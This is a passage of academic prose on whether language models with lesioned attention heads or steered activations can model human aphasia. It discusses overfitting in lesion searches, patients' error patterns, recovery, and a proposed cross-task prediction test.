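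*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, whose removal made the model sound aphasic. A classifier trained on patients retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich labelled the models' answers, and experts agreed with 90% of its labels. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. But the lesions that produced Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. On new prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, although the models' language was still generally worse. The search had found lesions that produced the right kind of answer to one question, much as an unrestricted mapping can fit the examples used to find it.

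The same researchers also left the models intact and added to the models' activity the average difference between reading patients' speech and reading healthy people's speech. This method carried over to new prompts much better, and the classifier assigned 67 of 153 answers to the intended type. But the added activity came from reading patients' words, so it may simply make the model imitate them, as an actor with an undamaged brain can.

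### What patients' errors can decide

Lesion data are most useful for ruling out a proposed shared model. When naming pictures, some of Yang and colleagues' patients often replaced the correct word with a real word that sounds like it. These patients made such errors on 38% of the pictures on average. In the damaged network, these errors peaked at about 8% of responses, even in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network does not index words by sound. If so, a model in which similar-sounding words compete for selection might describe the patients but would not describe this network.

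Researchers can also use the pattern of errors to rank rival models that predict the same overall accuracy. Suppose one model predicts that half of a patient's errors will be semantic and half formal, while another predicts 90% semantic and 10% formal. If the patient makes five errors of each kind, and the errors are independent, the odds shift towards the first model by a factor of (0.5 × 0.5)⁵/(0.9 × 0.1)⁵, or about 165.

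Researchers can seldom tell from a lesion which value a variable was carrying. In the pairs task, silencing the same variable caused opposite errors in two systems that encoded it in opposite ways. The problem is worse with a patient, because nobody recorded the lost neurons before the stroke, and the experimenter cannot restore them or set them to another value. The experimenter can infer from the patient's errors that something is missing, but not which value its absence now represents to the rest of the brain.

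Patients have also had time to recover. Those in Yang and colleagues' study were on average almost four years past their stroke, whereas the researchers tested the network immediately after damaging it. Retraining could imitate recovery. According to Yang and colleagues, *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) partly restored a damaged language model by retraining its surviving components. But the amount and kind of retraining are then extra settings that researchers could adjust until the network's errors match the patients'.

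Strokes also differ from patient to patient. A stroke often damages neighbouring regions together because they share a blood supply, which makes their contributions hard to separate. In Fridriksson and colleagues' data, naming errors explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region. A network matched to the average patient may not match any individual patient, as with the rats that use different strategies for the same task.

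A better test would fit the damage to a patient's errors on one task and use it to predict the same patient's errors on another. Fridriksson and colleagues have naming and sentence-completion data from the same patient database and have given both tasks to the same network. For each patient with both sets of scores, they could find the damage that best reproduces the naming errors, keep it fixed, and predict the sentence-completion errors. They should compare this prediction with the average sentence-completion errors of other patients who make similar naming errors. If the damaged network does not predict the errors better than that average, it adds nothing to what the patients' records predict without it.
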